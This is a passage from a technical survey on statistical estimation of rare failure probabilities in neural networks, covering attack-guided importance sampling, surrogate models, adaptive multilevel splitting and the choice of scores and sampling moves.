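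An adversarial attack is an algorithm that changes an input slightly until the network gives a wrong answer, usually by following the gradient of the score. Under independent Gaussian noise of equal strength, the nearest violation is also the most probable, so an attack that minimizes Euclidean distance is in effect a search for a dominating point. Such an attack needs no integer variables or proof of optimality, so it can run on networks much too large for the exact search.

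*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset) criticizes earlier rare-event methods for treating classifiers as black boxes even though deep-learning software makes gradients readily available. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to guide importance sampling towards vulnerable inputs. Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) includes a procedure of this kind. It searches for the most probable failure point, using an attack from a standard library or another optimizer, and then runs importance sampling based on that point. In such a procedure, q is usually a Gaussian centred on the failure point, with the same covariance as π0.

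The failure point also gives an estimate that takes much less computation, through the first-order reliability method (FORM) from structural engineering. FORM replaces the boundary of the violating set with a flat plane through the failure point. If the point is β standard deviations from the mean, the estimate is Φ(−β). A second-order version, SORM, adds a correction for curvature. Neither method draws samples, so neither can show whether the boundary has a different shape farther away. For the violating set with 1,568 dominating points, FORM gives 9.9 × 10^-10, and the true probability is about 1,568 times higher. Importance sampling can correct for the shape of the boundary around the failure point, but with a single centre it would also miss nearly all of p in this example.

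How precise an attack must be depends on whether its error is in distance or direction. In the one-dimensional example, if the attack stops at 7 instead of 6, the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error rises only from 690 to about 1,100. An error of 20 degrees in direction requires far more samples, as the earlier calculation showed. With 784 inputs, an error of just 0.07 standard deviations in each irrelevant coordinate is enough to turn the direction by 20 degrees. With 150,528 inputs, a common size for ImageNet photographs, 0.005 standard deviations is enough.

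This sensitivity may partly explain why the method fails on very large inputs. Tit and Furon report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They compare their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling. But they acknowledge that their method cannot handle data of ImageNet's dimension and that it relies on the attack being effective. Tit's *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024) also describes the difficulty of applying traditional reliability methods to high-dimensional data.

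Each step of an attack requires a run of the network and a gradient computation, so a fair comparison with splitting has to count these steps as well as the final samples. For a very rare violation, the attack can still easily save more computation than it uses. In the Gaussian example, even a thousand gradient steps would take little computation compared with the 10^11 runs that plain Monte Carlo needs.

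An attack does not prove that it has found the nearest violation or that no others exist. Running it from many starting points can find several violations to use as centres for a mixture, but it may not find them all, and q may then miss a violating region entirely. If every attack fails, the analyst has no centre for q and no evidence that p is zero.

Random noise may almost never hit a violation, even one close to the original input. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) defines a risk measure that relates adversarial examples to random perturbations of the same size, and uses it to examine when attacks are a reasonable proxy for robustness to noise. An attack can be useful for importance sampling without being such a proxy, because it only has to show where to sample.

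### Learning a stand-in for the violating set

An exact search needs the network's weights, and a gradient-based attack needs its gradients. A driving algorithm inside a traffic simulator may provide neither. It may also take minutes per run and return only "crash" or "no crash". One solution is to train a faster model, called a surrogate, on a limited number of runs and use it to work out where the violations are.

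If we use the surrogate only to choose q, and still check each draw for a violation on the real system, the surrogate's errors make the estimate noisier but leave it unbiased, as long as q covers all the violations. If we also use the surrogate to identify violations, its errors bias the estimate. Suppose the real threshold in the one-dimensional example is 6. A surrogate that puts it at 6.1 would give about half the true probability, and one that puts it at 5.9 would give nearly twice. More samples from q would not correct either error.

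Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, deliberately errs on the high side. Bai, He and colleagues (2020) introduced it in an early version, and Arief and colleagues published a revised version in 2021. The method works in these steps:

1. Run the real system on a set of inputs and label each one as safe or as a violation.
2. Train a ReLU network to separate the two groups.
3. Lower the network's decision threshold until its predicted violating set should contain the whole of the real one.
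4. Find the dominating points of the predicted set with the mixed-integer search, and build the mixture q.
5. Estimate the probability of the predicted set by importance sampling.

The predicted set is larger than the real one, so its probability is an upper bound on p. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Safety-Critical Systems* calls the guarantee a "relaxed efficiency certificate". It is relaxed in that it protects against underestimating p but allows overestimation. This suits a safety test, where an undetected underestimate is the more dangerous error, but a loose boundary can make the bound far too high. If the predicted threshold were 5.5 instead of 6, the bound would be 19 times p.

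Step 3 requires an assumption, because finitely many runs cannot show what happens between the tested inputs. Deep-PrAE assumes that the violating set is monotone, meaning that increasing any coordinate of a violating input produces another violation. A safe run then proves that every input with smaller coordinates is also safe. The assumption can be reasonable in a driving test if the coordinates measure, say, how hard the car in front brakes, but not for images, where making a pixel brighter can create or remove an error.

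Arief, Cen and colleagues, in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), object that the certified approach gives only an upper bound, and only under certain conditions. Their alternative, Deep Importance Sampling, uses a deep network to construct an efficient q and aims to estimate p itself. In their tests for autonomous vehicles, it needed 43 times fewer samples than naive sampling. With the same reduction, estimating p = 10^-9 to 10% accuracy would still take more than two billion runs, although the advantage of importance sampling usually grows as violations become rarer. A code release for a later version of the certified method, safeai-lab's *Deep-PrAE*, advertises estimates as small as 10^-24. Plain counting could not check a figure that small, but numerical integration could for the release's two-dimensional example.

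Bayesian safety validation is designed for systems that report only pass or fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). It uses a Gaussian process as a surrogate for the system. This statistical model predicts the outcome at untested inputs from the results at nearby ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A transformation keeps the predictions between 0 and 1 so they can represent the chance of failure.

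After each round of tests, the method refits the surrogate and picks three kinds of new inputs: those where the surrogate is most uncertain, likely inputs along the predicted boundary between pass and fail, and samples from the predicted failure region. The method then estimates the failure probability from the surrogate by importance sampling. Moss and colleagues applied it to a neural network that detects runways for an aircraft, varying a few parameters of the landing approach rather than the individual pixels of the camera image.

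Bayesian safety validation works without a graded score or a monotone violating set, but it assumes that nearby inputs tend to behave alike, so it can miss a small failure region between the tested inputs. Each added input dimension multiplies the number of tests needed to cover a region. The method uses the surrogate to classify inputs as failures, so errors in the surrogate's boundary carry over to the estimate.

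The usual approach uses some runs of the real system to train a surrogate and separate runs for the final estimate. To get more out of each run, *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same runs to train both a Gaussian process and an approximation of the zero-variance distribution. It builds the approximation by kernel density estimation, which adds together small smooth bumps centered at a set of points. In the paper's experiments, the method beat earlier ones based on Gaussian processes. The method applies to computationally intensive simulations in general, not specifically to neural networks. The number of points that kernel density estimation needs grows rapidly with dimension, so the method suits a simulator with a few adjustable parameters better than a classifier whose inputs have thousands of pixels.

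## Adaptive multilevel splitting, step by step

Unlike importance sampling, adaptive multilevel splitting doesn't need a distribution that favours violations. It draws inputs from π0, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes altered copies of them. It then repeats the selection and copying until the copies violate the property. The estimate of p is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

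### A product of larger probabilities

Choose rising levels −∞ = L_0 < L_1 < … < L_K = 0. An input that reaches level L_k has also reached L_(k−1), so

P(s(X) ≥ L_k) = P(s(X) ≥ L_(k−1)) × P(s(X) ≥ L_k | s(X) ≥ L_(k−1)).

Every input reaches L_0. Applying the formula at each level in turn gives

p = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_K, with P_k = P(s(X) ≥ L_k | s(X) ≥ L_(k−1)).

10^-9 is the product of nine factors of 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate, since 900 independent draws give a relative error of 10%. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, where a violation is any x ≥ 6, the nine thresholds are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00.

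The spacing of the levels matters. If N independent draws estimate each factor separately, the squared relative error of the product is approximately

Σ (1−P_k)/(N P_k).

Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, note that for a given number of levels it is best to make all the factors equal. For example, two factors of 0.01 give p = 10^-4 with a squared relative error of 198/N. Factors of 0.1 and 0.001 give the same p, but the squared error is 1,008/N because the smaller factor is much harder to estimate. An analyst can't choose levels in advance that make the factors equal without knowing how the scores are distributed, so the adaptive version sets each level from the scores of the current sample. Cérou and Guyader prove that, as the number of particles grows, the adaptive version is as precise as using the best fixed levels.

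*Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces the idea of splitting to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. Kahn and Harris published a version in 1951 for particles passing through matter. Au and Beck's subset simulation (2001), from structural engineering, uses Markov chains to produce the samples at each level. Webb and colleagues started from a 2011 version by Guyader and colleagues.

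### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of particles N, the fraction ρ to keep in each round, the number of moves M and a floor P_min. The algorithm of Webb and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Draw N particles from π0 and compute their scores. Set the running estimate to 1.
2. Sort the scores and set the level L to the score that a fraction ρ of the particles reach, or to zero if that score is above zero.
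3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles with s(x) ≥ L. If the result is below P_min, stop and report zero.
4. Discard the particles below L. Draw N particles with replacement from the survivors.
5. Apply M moves to each particle. Each move is a Metropolis–Hastings step whose target is π0 restricted to inputs with s(x) ≥ L.
6. If L is below zero, return to step 2. Otherwise, report the running estimate and the N particles, all of which now violate the property.

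With ρ = 0.1, step 4 makes about ten copies of each survivor. The moves in step 5 spread these copies over the part of the input region above L. If M is too small, the copies stay close together, and the next round provides much less information than N independent draws would. The version by Guyader and colleagues moves only the copies that replace discarded particles. Webb and colleagues also move the survivors, so less similarity between particles builds up from one level to the next.

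If no two particles have the same score, the fraction in step 3 is exactly ρ in every round except the last. The estimate is then ρ^(K−1) times the last fraction, and all the random error comes from where the levels fall. If the first N draws happen to score unusually high, the first level is too high. Fewer than a fraction ρ of inputs from π0 would reach it, but the algorithm still uses ρ as the factor. The run reaches zero too early and overestimates p.

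Splitting keeps the survivors instead of fitting a distribution to them as the cross-entropy method does, so it has no covariance matrix to estimate and no weights that could degenerate. In high dimensions, though, the moves may need many more steps to spread the copies out.

Each violating particle is a counterexample to the property, and together these particles approximate a sample from π0 restricted to violations. Webb and colleagues suggest that such examples could help train a more robust network.

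### The cost at one in a billion

Take p = 10^-9 with ρ = 0.1, N = 10^4 and M = 1000. Each round lowers the running estimate by a factor of ten, so the run needs nine levels. (In practice the ninth level may land slightly below zero, and a tenth round with a factor close to 1 then finishes the run.) Under ideal sampling, each factor contributes (1−ρ)/(ρN) to the squared relative error, so

relative error ≈ √(K(1−ρ)/(ρN)) = √(9 × 9/10^4) = 9%.

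Each round of moves takes N × M = 10^7 runs of the network, so nine rounds take 9 × 10^7. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 1.2 × 10^11 runs for the same relative error, roughly 1,400 times as many. The real error of splitting is larger than 9%, because the copies are not fully independent even after a thousand moves.

The advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows quickly as violations become rarer. At p = 10^-18, splitting needs 18 levels and twice as many particles to keep the error at 9%. This takes 3.6 × 10^8 runs, four times as many as before, while plain Monte Carlo would need a billion times as many as before. In general, the number of runs splitting needs for a fixed relative error grows as the square of log p, provided the same M is enough at every level.

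For common violations, however, the moves make splitting use more runs than plain Monte Carlo. At p = 10^-3, splitting with these settings takes 3 × 10^7 runs to reach an idealised error of 5%, while plain Monte Carlo takes about 370,000. The two methods need the same number of runs for the same error at around p = 4 × 10^-6.

Published comparisons sometimes don't count the moves. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes subset simulation as reducing the number of samples from 100/p to about N × |log10 p|. For p = 10^-5 and N = 20,000, that is a drop from 10^7 samples to 10^5. The formula counts only one sample per particle at each level. With M = 1000 moves per particle at each level, subset simulation would need 10^8 runs of the network, more than the 10^7 needed for plain Monte Carlo.

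The value of ρ has only a mild effect on the idealised cost. A larger ρ makes each factor easier to estimate but requires more levels. If every particle moves M times in each round, the number of runs needed for a given relative error is proportional to

(1−ρ)/(ρ (ln ρ)²).

This is smallest at about ρ = 0.2. It is 10% higher at ρ = 0.1 and 35% higher at ρ = 0.5.

Elapsed time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. All N particles can move at once if they fit in memory, but each particle's moves must run in sequence, and so must the levels. The example above therefore takes 9,000 sequential steps, each with a batch of 10^4 inputs. Plain Monte Carlo has no such limit because its draws are independent.

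### Why the algorithm needs a floor

If no input violates the property, every score is below zero. The levels then rise towards the highest score the particles can reach, and the stopping condition is never met. Earlier users of splitting could often assume that the rare event was possible, but someone testing a neural network can't, because the property may hold for every input.

Webb and colleagues solved this with the floor P_min. The running estimate can only fall, because each round multiplies it by a fraction. Once it drops below P_min, the final estimate would be below P_min too, so the algorithm can stop and report zero without losing any result the user cares about. The floor also limits the length of a run. In one experiment, they set it to e^-250, or about 3 × 10^-109. With ρ = 0.1, the running estimate falls below that after 109 levels.

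Lowering the floor takes little extra computation because the number of levels grows only logarithmically as the floor drops. Lowering P_min from 10^-9 to 10^-18 doubles the longest possible run. But p may be above the floor even when the method reports zero, if the estimate is too low or the moves never reached the violations.

### A test with known answers

The first experiment used the car-trajectory network from earlier, with its 500 formally checked properties, 172 of which can be violated. The network has six inputs, a layer of 40 linear units, a max-pooling layer and 19 ReLU units. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on every property with ρ = 0.1, N = 10^4 and M = 1000, using a uniform π0 and random-walk moves.

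Splitting found violations for all 172 properties that have them, including the 8 that plain Monte Carlo had missed with 10^10 draws. It correctly returned zero for the other 328, but this is weak evidence because no sampling method can find a violation that does not exist. The 172 successes are stronger evidence, but only for a network with six inputs.

Over 30 repeated runs per property, the estimates varied so little that error bars of three standard errors were barely visible. They also agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever it had enough hits. The eight properties that plain Monte Carlo missed have no such check.

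A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the 10^10 plain draws. Webb and colleagues report even larger speed-ups when violations were common, but those figures depend on a baseline of 10^10 draws, far more than plain Monte Carlo needs in such cases.

They then tried ρ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, N between 10^3 and 10^5, and M between 100 and 1000. They used only properties with p above about 3 × 10^-7 so that they had an accurate reference. Changing N made no visible difference. Raising ρ introduced a bias, which was larger for rarer violations, although in theory a larger ρ gives a smaller variance. The number of moves, M, hardly mattered at ρ = 0.1 but mattered a great deal at 0.25 and 0.5.

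One possible explanation is that small errors build up over the levels. Reaching 3 × 10^-7 takes about 7 levels at ρ = 0.1 and 22 at ρ = 0.5, and each level starts from particles that the previous moves have not fully separated. Webb and colleagues chose ρ = 0.1 as a good compromise between bias and variance. For splitting in general, Cérou and Guyader suggest a typical value of 0.75, so the best choice probably depends on how well the moves work.

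### Image classifiers

The next experiments tested whether splitting still works on networks with many inputs. Webb and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and took ten test images from each dataset. They counted a violation when uniform noise of at most ε per pixel changed the network's label for an image. They ran splitting at several values of ε with N = 10^4 and ρ = 0.1, and compared the results with estimates from 5 × 10^9 plain draws when violations were common enough for plain sampling to estimate. A plain estimate took about 20 minutes, and a splitting estimate took a few minutes.

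The estimates matched plain Monte Carlo at large ε and fell along a smooth curve as ε shrank. On MNIST, with 784 inputs, M = 250 gave acceptable accuracy and M = 1000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, needed more moves for comparable accuracy, so the experiments used values of M up to 2000. The smallest probabilities had no plain Monte Carlo estimates for comparison, so the evidence for accuracy there is that the estimates settled as M increased. That supports the results, but the estimates could also settle on a wrong value if more moves of the same kind still failed to reach some of the violations.

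The largest network was the two-million-parameter classifier from earlier, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Memory limited N to 300 particles. A splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, against about an hour for 5 million plain draws, and the two estimates agreed. However, 5 million draws give a relative error of 10% or less only when p is at least 2 × 10^-5, so the check covers only fairly common violations. At p = 10^-9, the formula for ideal sampling gives a relative error of 52% with 300 particles, which is still small enough to tell 10^-9 from 10^-10.

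### A comparison with certificates

Webb and colleagues also used splitting to track a network's violation probability during robust training. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST normally for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with a method by Wong and Kolter. That method computes an outer bound on the outputs that noise up to a given size could produce, and trains the network to classify correctly even in the worst case within that bound. They raised the noise size from 0.01 to 0.1 during this second phase.

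At several stages of the robust training, p was estimated for 50 test images at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before this training. Its robustness improved steadily at 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes. Training against small noise therefore eventually made the network less robust to larger noise, which a yes-or-no certificate for ε = 0.1 would not have revealed.

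Wong and Kolter's bound can also certify that no violation exists around an image. It may fail to certify a robust image, because the bound covers outputs that the network never produces. The share of certified images is therefore a lower limit on the share that are robust. The share for which splitting returns zero is an upper limit, because splitting always returns zero for a robust image but may also do so when violations are very rare. Each such miss makes the upper limit looser but does not invalidate it.

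Webb and colleagues could not compute the certificates at ε = 0.2 or 0.3, or at 0.1 during the first 31 passes, because they needed too much memory. Splitting did not have this problem. Webb and colleagues add that lowering P_min can make their upper limit arbitrarily tight, but this is true only if the particles reach violations whenever violations exist.

### Robustness over a whole data distribution

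The violation probability around one photograph is a poor guide to the probability around another. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore consider the share of all realistic inputs whose local violation probability is below a threshold t. They generate these inputs with a program that draws handwritten characters stroke by stroke, much as a person would. The share as a function of t shows how robust the classifier is across the whole distribution.

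Applying splitting to every generated image would take too long, so Li and colleagues combine it with a faster approximation. They make 200 noisy copies of an image and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logit margin. If the margin were normally distributed, the violation probability would be Φ(μ/σ). For example, a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2 would give Φ(−6), or about 10^-9. The normal assumption is reasonable for small noise, because the change in the margin is then close to a sum of many small contributions from separate pixels.

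The approximation is least reliable far out in the tail. Li and colleagues correct it with a method they call ACE. They run splitting on a subset of the images, fit a straight line relating the logarithms of the two estimates, and use the line to correct the approximation for the remaining images.

In about two hours, splitting alone could process 70 images. It estimated that 87.6% of images had p below 10^-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points over 30 repetitions. ACE used splitting on 60 images and the fitted line on another 740, in slightly less time, and estimated 86.4% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Plain Monte Carlo could process 25 images in the same time and found no violations at this level of rarity.

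The smaller standard deviation shows that ACE is more repeatable, but it would not reveal a shared bias. Li and colleagues ran splitting with 200 particles and only 10 moves per level. Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 moves for acceptable accuracy on images of the same size, though with a different network. Li and colleagues had no independent reference values for the rare cases and judged the fitted line against the splitting results. If 10 moves were too few, the error would carry over to every prediction.

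### Driving simulations

A driving simulation draws random values at every time step, and a failure often results from a series of small errors. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) applies splitting to a four-second lane change. The car has to avoid an obstacle while its detector makes random errors, which are generated by a statistical model fitted to real lidar data. The goal is to estimate the probability that the car breaks a given traffic rule.

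The score comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. One such rule is "the distance to the car in front always stays above the safe minimum". Corso and colleagues explain that each rule has a robustness value, which is large when the simulation stays far from breaking the rule and negative when the simulation breaks it. The score s can be the negative of this value.

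When each particle is a complete run of a simulator, the algorithm can also refresh the particles in a different way. To replace a discarded run, it copies a survivor up to the moment when the survivor first crossed the current level, then simulates the rest with new random errors. The copied part already crosses the level, so the new run does too, and no Metropolis–Hastings step is necessary. The algorithm also stores the robustness value at every time step, so it doesn't have to recompute the values for the copied part.

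Innes and Ramamoorthy used 250 runs and discarded the 25 safest at each stage, so ρ was 0.9. They tested four rules and obtained reference values from 100,000 plain simulations.

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain, 250 runs | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10^-3 | 8.8 × 10^-3 | 1.2 × 10^-2 | 7.1 × 10^-6 |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 1.5 × 10^-3 | 0 | 7.6 × 10^-22 |
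| Do not hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10^-3 | 4.7 × 10^-3 | 0 | 4.4 × 10^-18 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 3.5 × 10^-4 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting came much closer than the cross-entropy method, which used a neural network as its biasing distribution. For the rule on holding up traffic, that distribution produced more failures as training went on, but the estimated failure probability kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the distribution had learned to produce a few unlikely failures. The Gaussian example with its mean at 10 had the same problem. It produced many violations but few of the likely ones.

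The comparison with plain sampling is less even because splitting used more simulations. At ρ = 0.9, splitting takes about 45 stages to reach the most common violation and 94 to reach the rarest. Including partial runs, that is roughly 1,400 to 2,600 simulations, compared with 250 for the plain baseline. With as many simulations as splitting, plain sampling would have produced, on average, between 3 and 13 violations of each of the first three rules.

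For the rarest rule, the splitting estimate was about seven times the reference value, which was based on only about five violations. The estimates also varied a lot between repetitions. For the safe-distance rule, the reported spread was about 70% of the estimate, compared with 14% from the formula for ideal sampling. Much of this difference is probably because runs that share the same past are far from independent.

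For the rarest rule, discarding too few or too many runs at each stage often led to what Innes and Ramamoorthy call extinction, where all remaining runs have the same robustness value. The algorithm then has no higher-scoring runs to copy and can't continue.

### Learned scores and language models

The most recent extensions change the space in which splitting measures progress. Wang and colleagues replace the hand-made score with one learned from labelled examples of failures and normal inputs. Their average error in estimating how often a network misclassifies noisy MNIST digits was 400 to 500 times smaller than with conventional subset simulation, even after they tuned the conventional version. They also applied their method to attempts to make a language model break its safety rules.

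*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) runs splitting on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing the next word or word fragment. Activations vary continuously, so they allow smaller moves than text, which can only change by whole words or fragments. The particles are drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations, and any error in the fit biases the estimate. Under a measure that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat all earlier ones on models with one and four layers and roughly tied with the best of them on a two-layer model.

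## The score function and the moves between samples

Besides the numerical settings, splitting requires the user to choose a score and a type of move. A poor choice of either can make the estimate badly wrong.

### Only the ranking matters

The algorithm uses the score to sort the particles, to set the level and to compare each candidate with that level. All three operations depend only on which of two inputs scores higher. If we replace s with f(s), where f is strictly increasing and f(0) = 0, the same random numbers produce the same survivors, accepted moves and estimate in exact arithmetic. Cubing the score, for example, changes only the numerical values of the levels.

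The proofs in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) replace each score with −ln of the probability that a random input scores higher. For any continuous score, these new values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Under ideal sampling, the accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the violation probability p and the algorithm's settings, but not otherwise on the network.

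Two scores that rank inputs differently can perform very differently in practice, because the ranking determines which inputs lie above each level and therefore how easily the moves can get from one such input to another.

### Logits or probabilities

A classifier usually converts its logits into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The score can be a margin between logits or between probabilities, and Tit and colleagues allow both in their 2021 test. The two margins are zero at the same inputs but can rank other inputs differently.

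For example, suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 for two different inputs. The two wrong classes have logits of 1 and −10 for the first input, and 0.8 and 0.8 for the second. The first input ranks higher by logit margin (−1 versus −1.2), but the second ranks higher by probability margin (−0.44 versus −0.46) because its two wrong classes together leave less probability for the correct class. With only two classes, the probability margin is tanh(m/2), where m is the logit margin, so the rankings agree.

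Even then, rounding can matter. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^-8 apart, so with two classes, the computed probability margin is exactly −1 once the logit margin falls below about −18. If a network is very confident on nearly all inputs, most particles tie at −1. The logit margin avoids this problem. So does the difference between the two log-probabilities, which equals the logit margin, if the software computes them directly from the logits.

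### Plateaus and ties

The theory of splitting assumes that the score of a random input has a continuous distribution, so that no single value has positive probability and two particles almost never tie. Bréhier and colleagues show that this condition is necessary only below the violation threshold, because the algorithm stops at that threshold. The score can therefore be exactly zero on every violation, but a plateau below zero violates the condition. A ReLU network can have such a plateau, because its logits are constant on any part of the input region where every unit in one of its layers outputs zero.

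Some versions of splitting replace only the lowest-scoring particle in each round and multiply the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. Suppose such a run has 1,000 particles, and 400 of them share the lowest score. The correct factor for getting past that score is 0.6. Under a strict threshold, every replacement must score above the shared value, so the run makes 400 replacements. Under a non-strict threshold, each replacement has a 40% chance of landing on the shared value again, so the run makes about 667 replacements.

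Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, derives a corrected factor for each version. The factor is 1 − r/N for a strict threshold and (N−1)/(N−1+r) for a non-strict one, where r is the number of replacements at the shared score.

| Threshold | Replacements | Usual factor, (1−1/N)^r | Corrected factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
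| Non-strict | about 667 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The usual formula is 12% too high in one case and 14% too low in the other. After ten such plateaus, the estimate would be about three times the true value or about a fifth of it. Adding particles doesn't help, because r grows in proportion to N.

Walter also offers a way to keep the usual formula, by giving each particle an extra random number between 0 and 1 to break ties between equal scores. The estimate then has the same statistical properties as with a continuous score, but its variance is slightly larger than that of the corrected non-strict version.

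Walter compared these versions on a logic problem with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions. The score was the number of conditions an assignment met, and the probability of meeting all of them was about 6 × 10^-20. The strict version had a much larger variance than the others. At some scores, only about 1% of the particles ranked higher, so a run with 1,000 particles had about ten survivors from which to estimate that factor and start the next moves.

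The algorithm of Webb and colleagues uses a non-strict threshold and counts the survivors, so its factors are correct even with ties, but it can get stuck. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 particles score −3, 570 score lower and 30 score higher. With ρ = 0.1, the level is −3, and 430 particles survive. After the moves, about 7% of the new particles score above −3. That is less than 10%, so the next level is again −3, every particle survives and the factor is 1. The run can repeat this for thousands of rounds, and the floor does not stop it because the running estimate no longer falls. With a strict threshold, the run would continue from the 30 higher particles, but if there were none, the estimate would be zero.

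In the extreme case, a property returns only pass or fail. If its score is −1 for a pass and 0 for a violation, there are no levels in between. The non-strict version stays at −1, while the strict version returns the fraction of violations among the first N draws, as plain Monte Carlo does. Breaking ties at random lets the run continue, but the moves can still reach a violation only by chance.

Ties can also occur in simulations. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) points out that several runs can reach the same highest score when time advances in discrete steps. The algorithm in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) replaces all runs that share the lowest score and stops if all runs share it. Innes and Ramamoorthy encountered this outcome, called extinction, in their driving simulations.

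### Scores for compound properties

Many properties combine several conditions, each with its own score. The combined score is the largest of these if any one condition is enough for a violation, and the smallest if a violation requires all of them. The logit margin uses the largest score, since any wrong class can score above the correct one and cause a violation. The aircraft score from earlier uses the smallest, since a violation requires the "clear of conflict" output to be no higher than each of the other four.

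Changing the units of one condition leaves the violating set unchanged but can change how samples rank. Suppose a violation occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other and closing at 100 knots or more. The score is the smaller of 500 − d and v − 100, where d is the distance in feet and v is the closing speed in knots. An encounter at 1,500 feet and 110 knots scores −1,000, and one at 1,400 feet and 40 knots scores −900, so the second ranks higher even though its closing speed is far too low for a violation. If we measure distance in miles, the scores are about −0.19 and −60, and the first ranks higher.

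If distance is measured in feet, passing a level depends mostly on distance, and speed has almost no effect until the aircraft are nearly within range. Dividing each condition's score by its typical spread under π0 gives a more balanced ranking. Counting how many conditions an input meets also avoids the problem of units, but it creates plateaus where many inputs have the same score.

### Random-walk moves

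Webb and colleagues use the simplest kind of move, a uniform random walk. When π0 is uniform on a box, such a walk can add a random shift of up to ±δε to each pixel and reject any candidate that leaves the box or falls below the level. Each pixel has an average chance of δ/4 of leaving the box, so all 784 pixels of a small image stay inside with probability (1 − δ/4)^784. To keep this probability at 23%, δ has to be about 0.007, so no pixel can move by more than 0.7% of ε. With 150,528 inputs, the limit is 0.004%. The acceptance rate is lower still, because some candidates that stay inside the box fall below the level.

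Small steps are usually accepted but barely separate the copies, while large steps are usually rejected and leave the particle where it was. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size to keep the acceptance rate near 0.234, a standard target from the theory of random walks in many dimensions. After each level's M moves, they halve the step size of every chain whose acceptance rate is below this target and multiply the step size of every other chain by 1.02.

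Undoing one halving of the step size takes 35 increases of 2%. A run with ρ = 0.1 that ends near 10^-9 has only about nine levels, so a chain that halves its step early never gets back to the original size. This keeps the moves small, which may be one reason the image classifiers needed so many of them.

### The Gaussian-preserving move

If π0 is a standard Gaussian, an ordinary random walk again works poorly in high dimensions, because adding noise lengthens the input vector on average and so makes it less probable. With a step of 0.1 per coordinate, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts about 16% of proposals in 784 dimensions and practically none in 150,528, even before the score is considered.

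A small change removes this problem. Tit and colleagues propose

x' = (x + hξ)/√(1 + h²),

where ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and h is the strength of the move. If x is standard Gaussian, each coordinate of x + hξ has variance 1 + h², and the division brings it back to 1. The pair (x, x') also has the same distribution as (x', x), so the proposal already satisfies the balance that the Metropolis–Hastings rule requires. The only remaining check is whether s(x') ≥ L.

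Statisticians call this move the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal and often write it as √(1−ω²)x + ωξ, which is the same formula with ω = h/√(1+h²). *Ensemble sampler for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2020) explains that the Gaussian alone never causes a rejection, so the acceptance rate does not fall to zero as dimensions are added. *Sequential Kalman Tuning of the t-preconditioned Crank-Nicolson algorithm* (2024) cites a stronger result: for a large class of targets, the influence of the chain's starting point fades at a rate that does not depend on the dimension.

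The level still limits how large h can be. In the example where a violation means that the first coordinate is at least 6, once the level has reached that threshold, a move from a particle at 6.1 succeeds 76% of the time with h = 0.1, 11% with h = 0.5 and less than 1% with h = 1. The division pulls the coordinate towards zero, to 5.46 on average with h = 0.5, and the move succeeds only if the noise brings it back to at least 6. These rates are the same whether the input has one coordinate or 784.

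The other 783 coordinates could change completely without affecting the score, but they must move with the same small h. With h = 0.1, it takes about 139 accepted moves to halve their correlation with their starting values. *Dimension-independent likelihood-informed MCMC* (2014) describes the same difficulty in statistical inference, where the few directions that the data constrain limit the step size in all the others. The paper's method uses different step sizes in different directions.

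### Turning uniform noise into Gaussian noise

The Gaussian-preserving move can also handle uniform noise after a change of coordinates. Draw a standard Gaussian number g for each pixel and set the noise in that pixel to

ε(2Φ(g) − 1).

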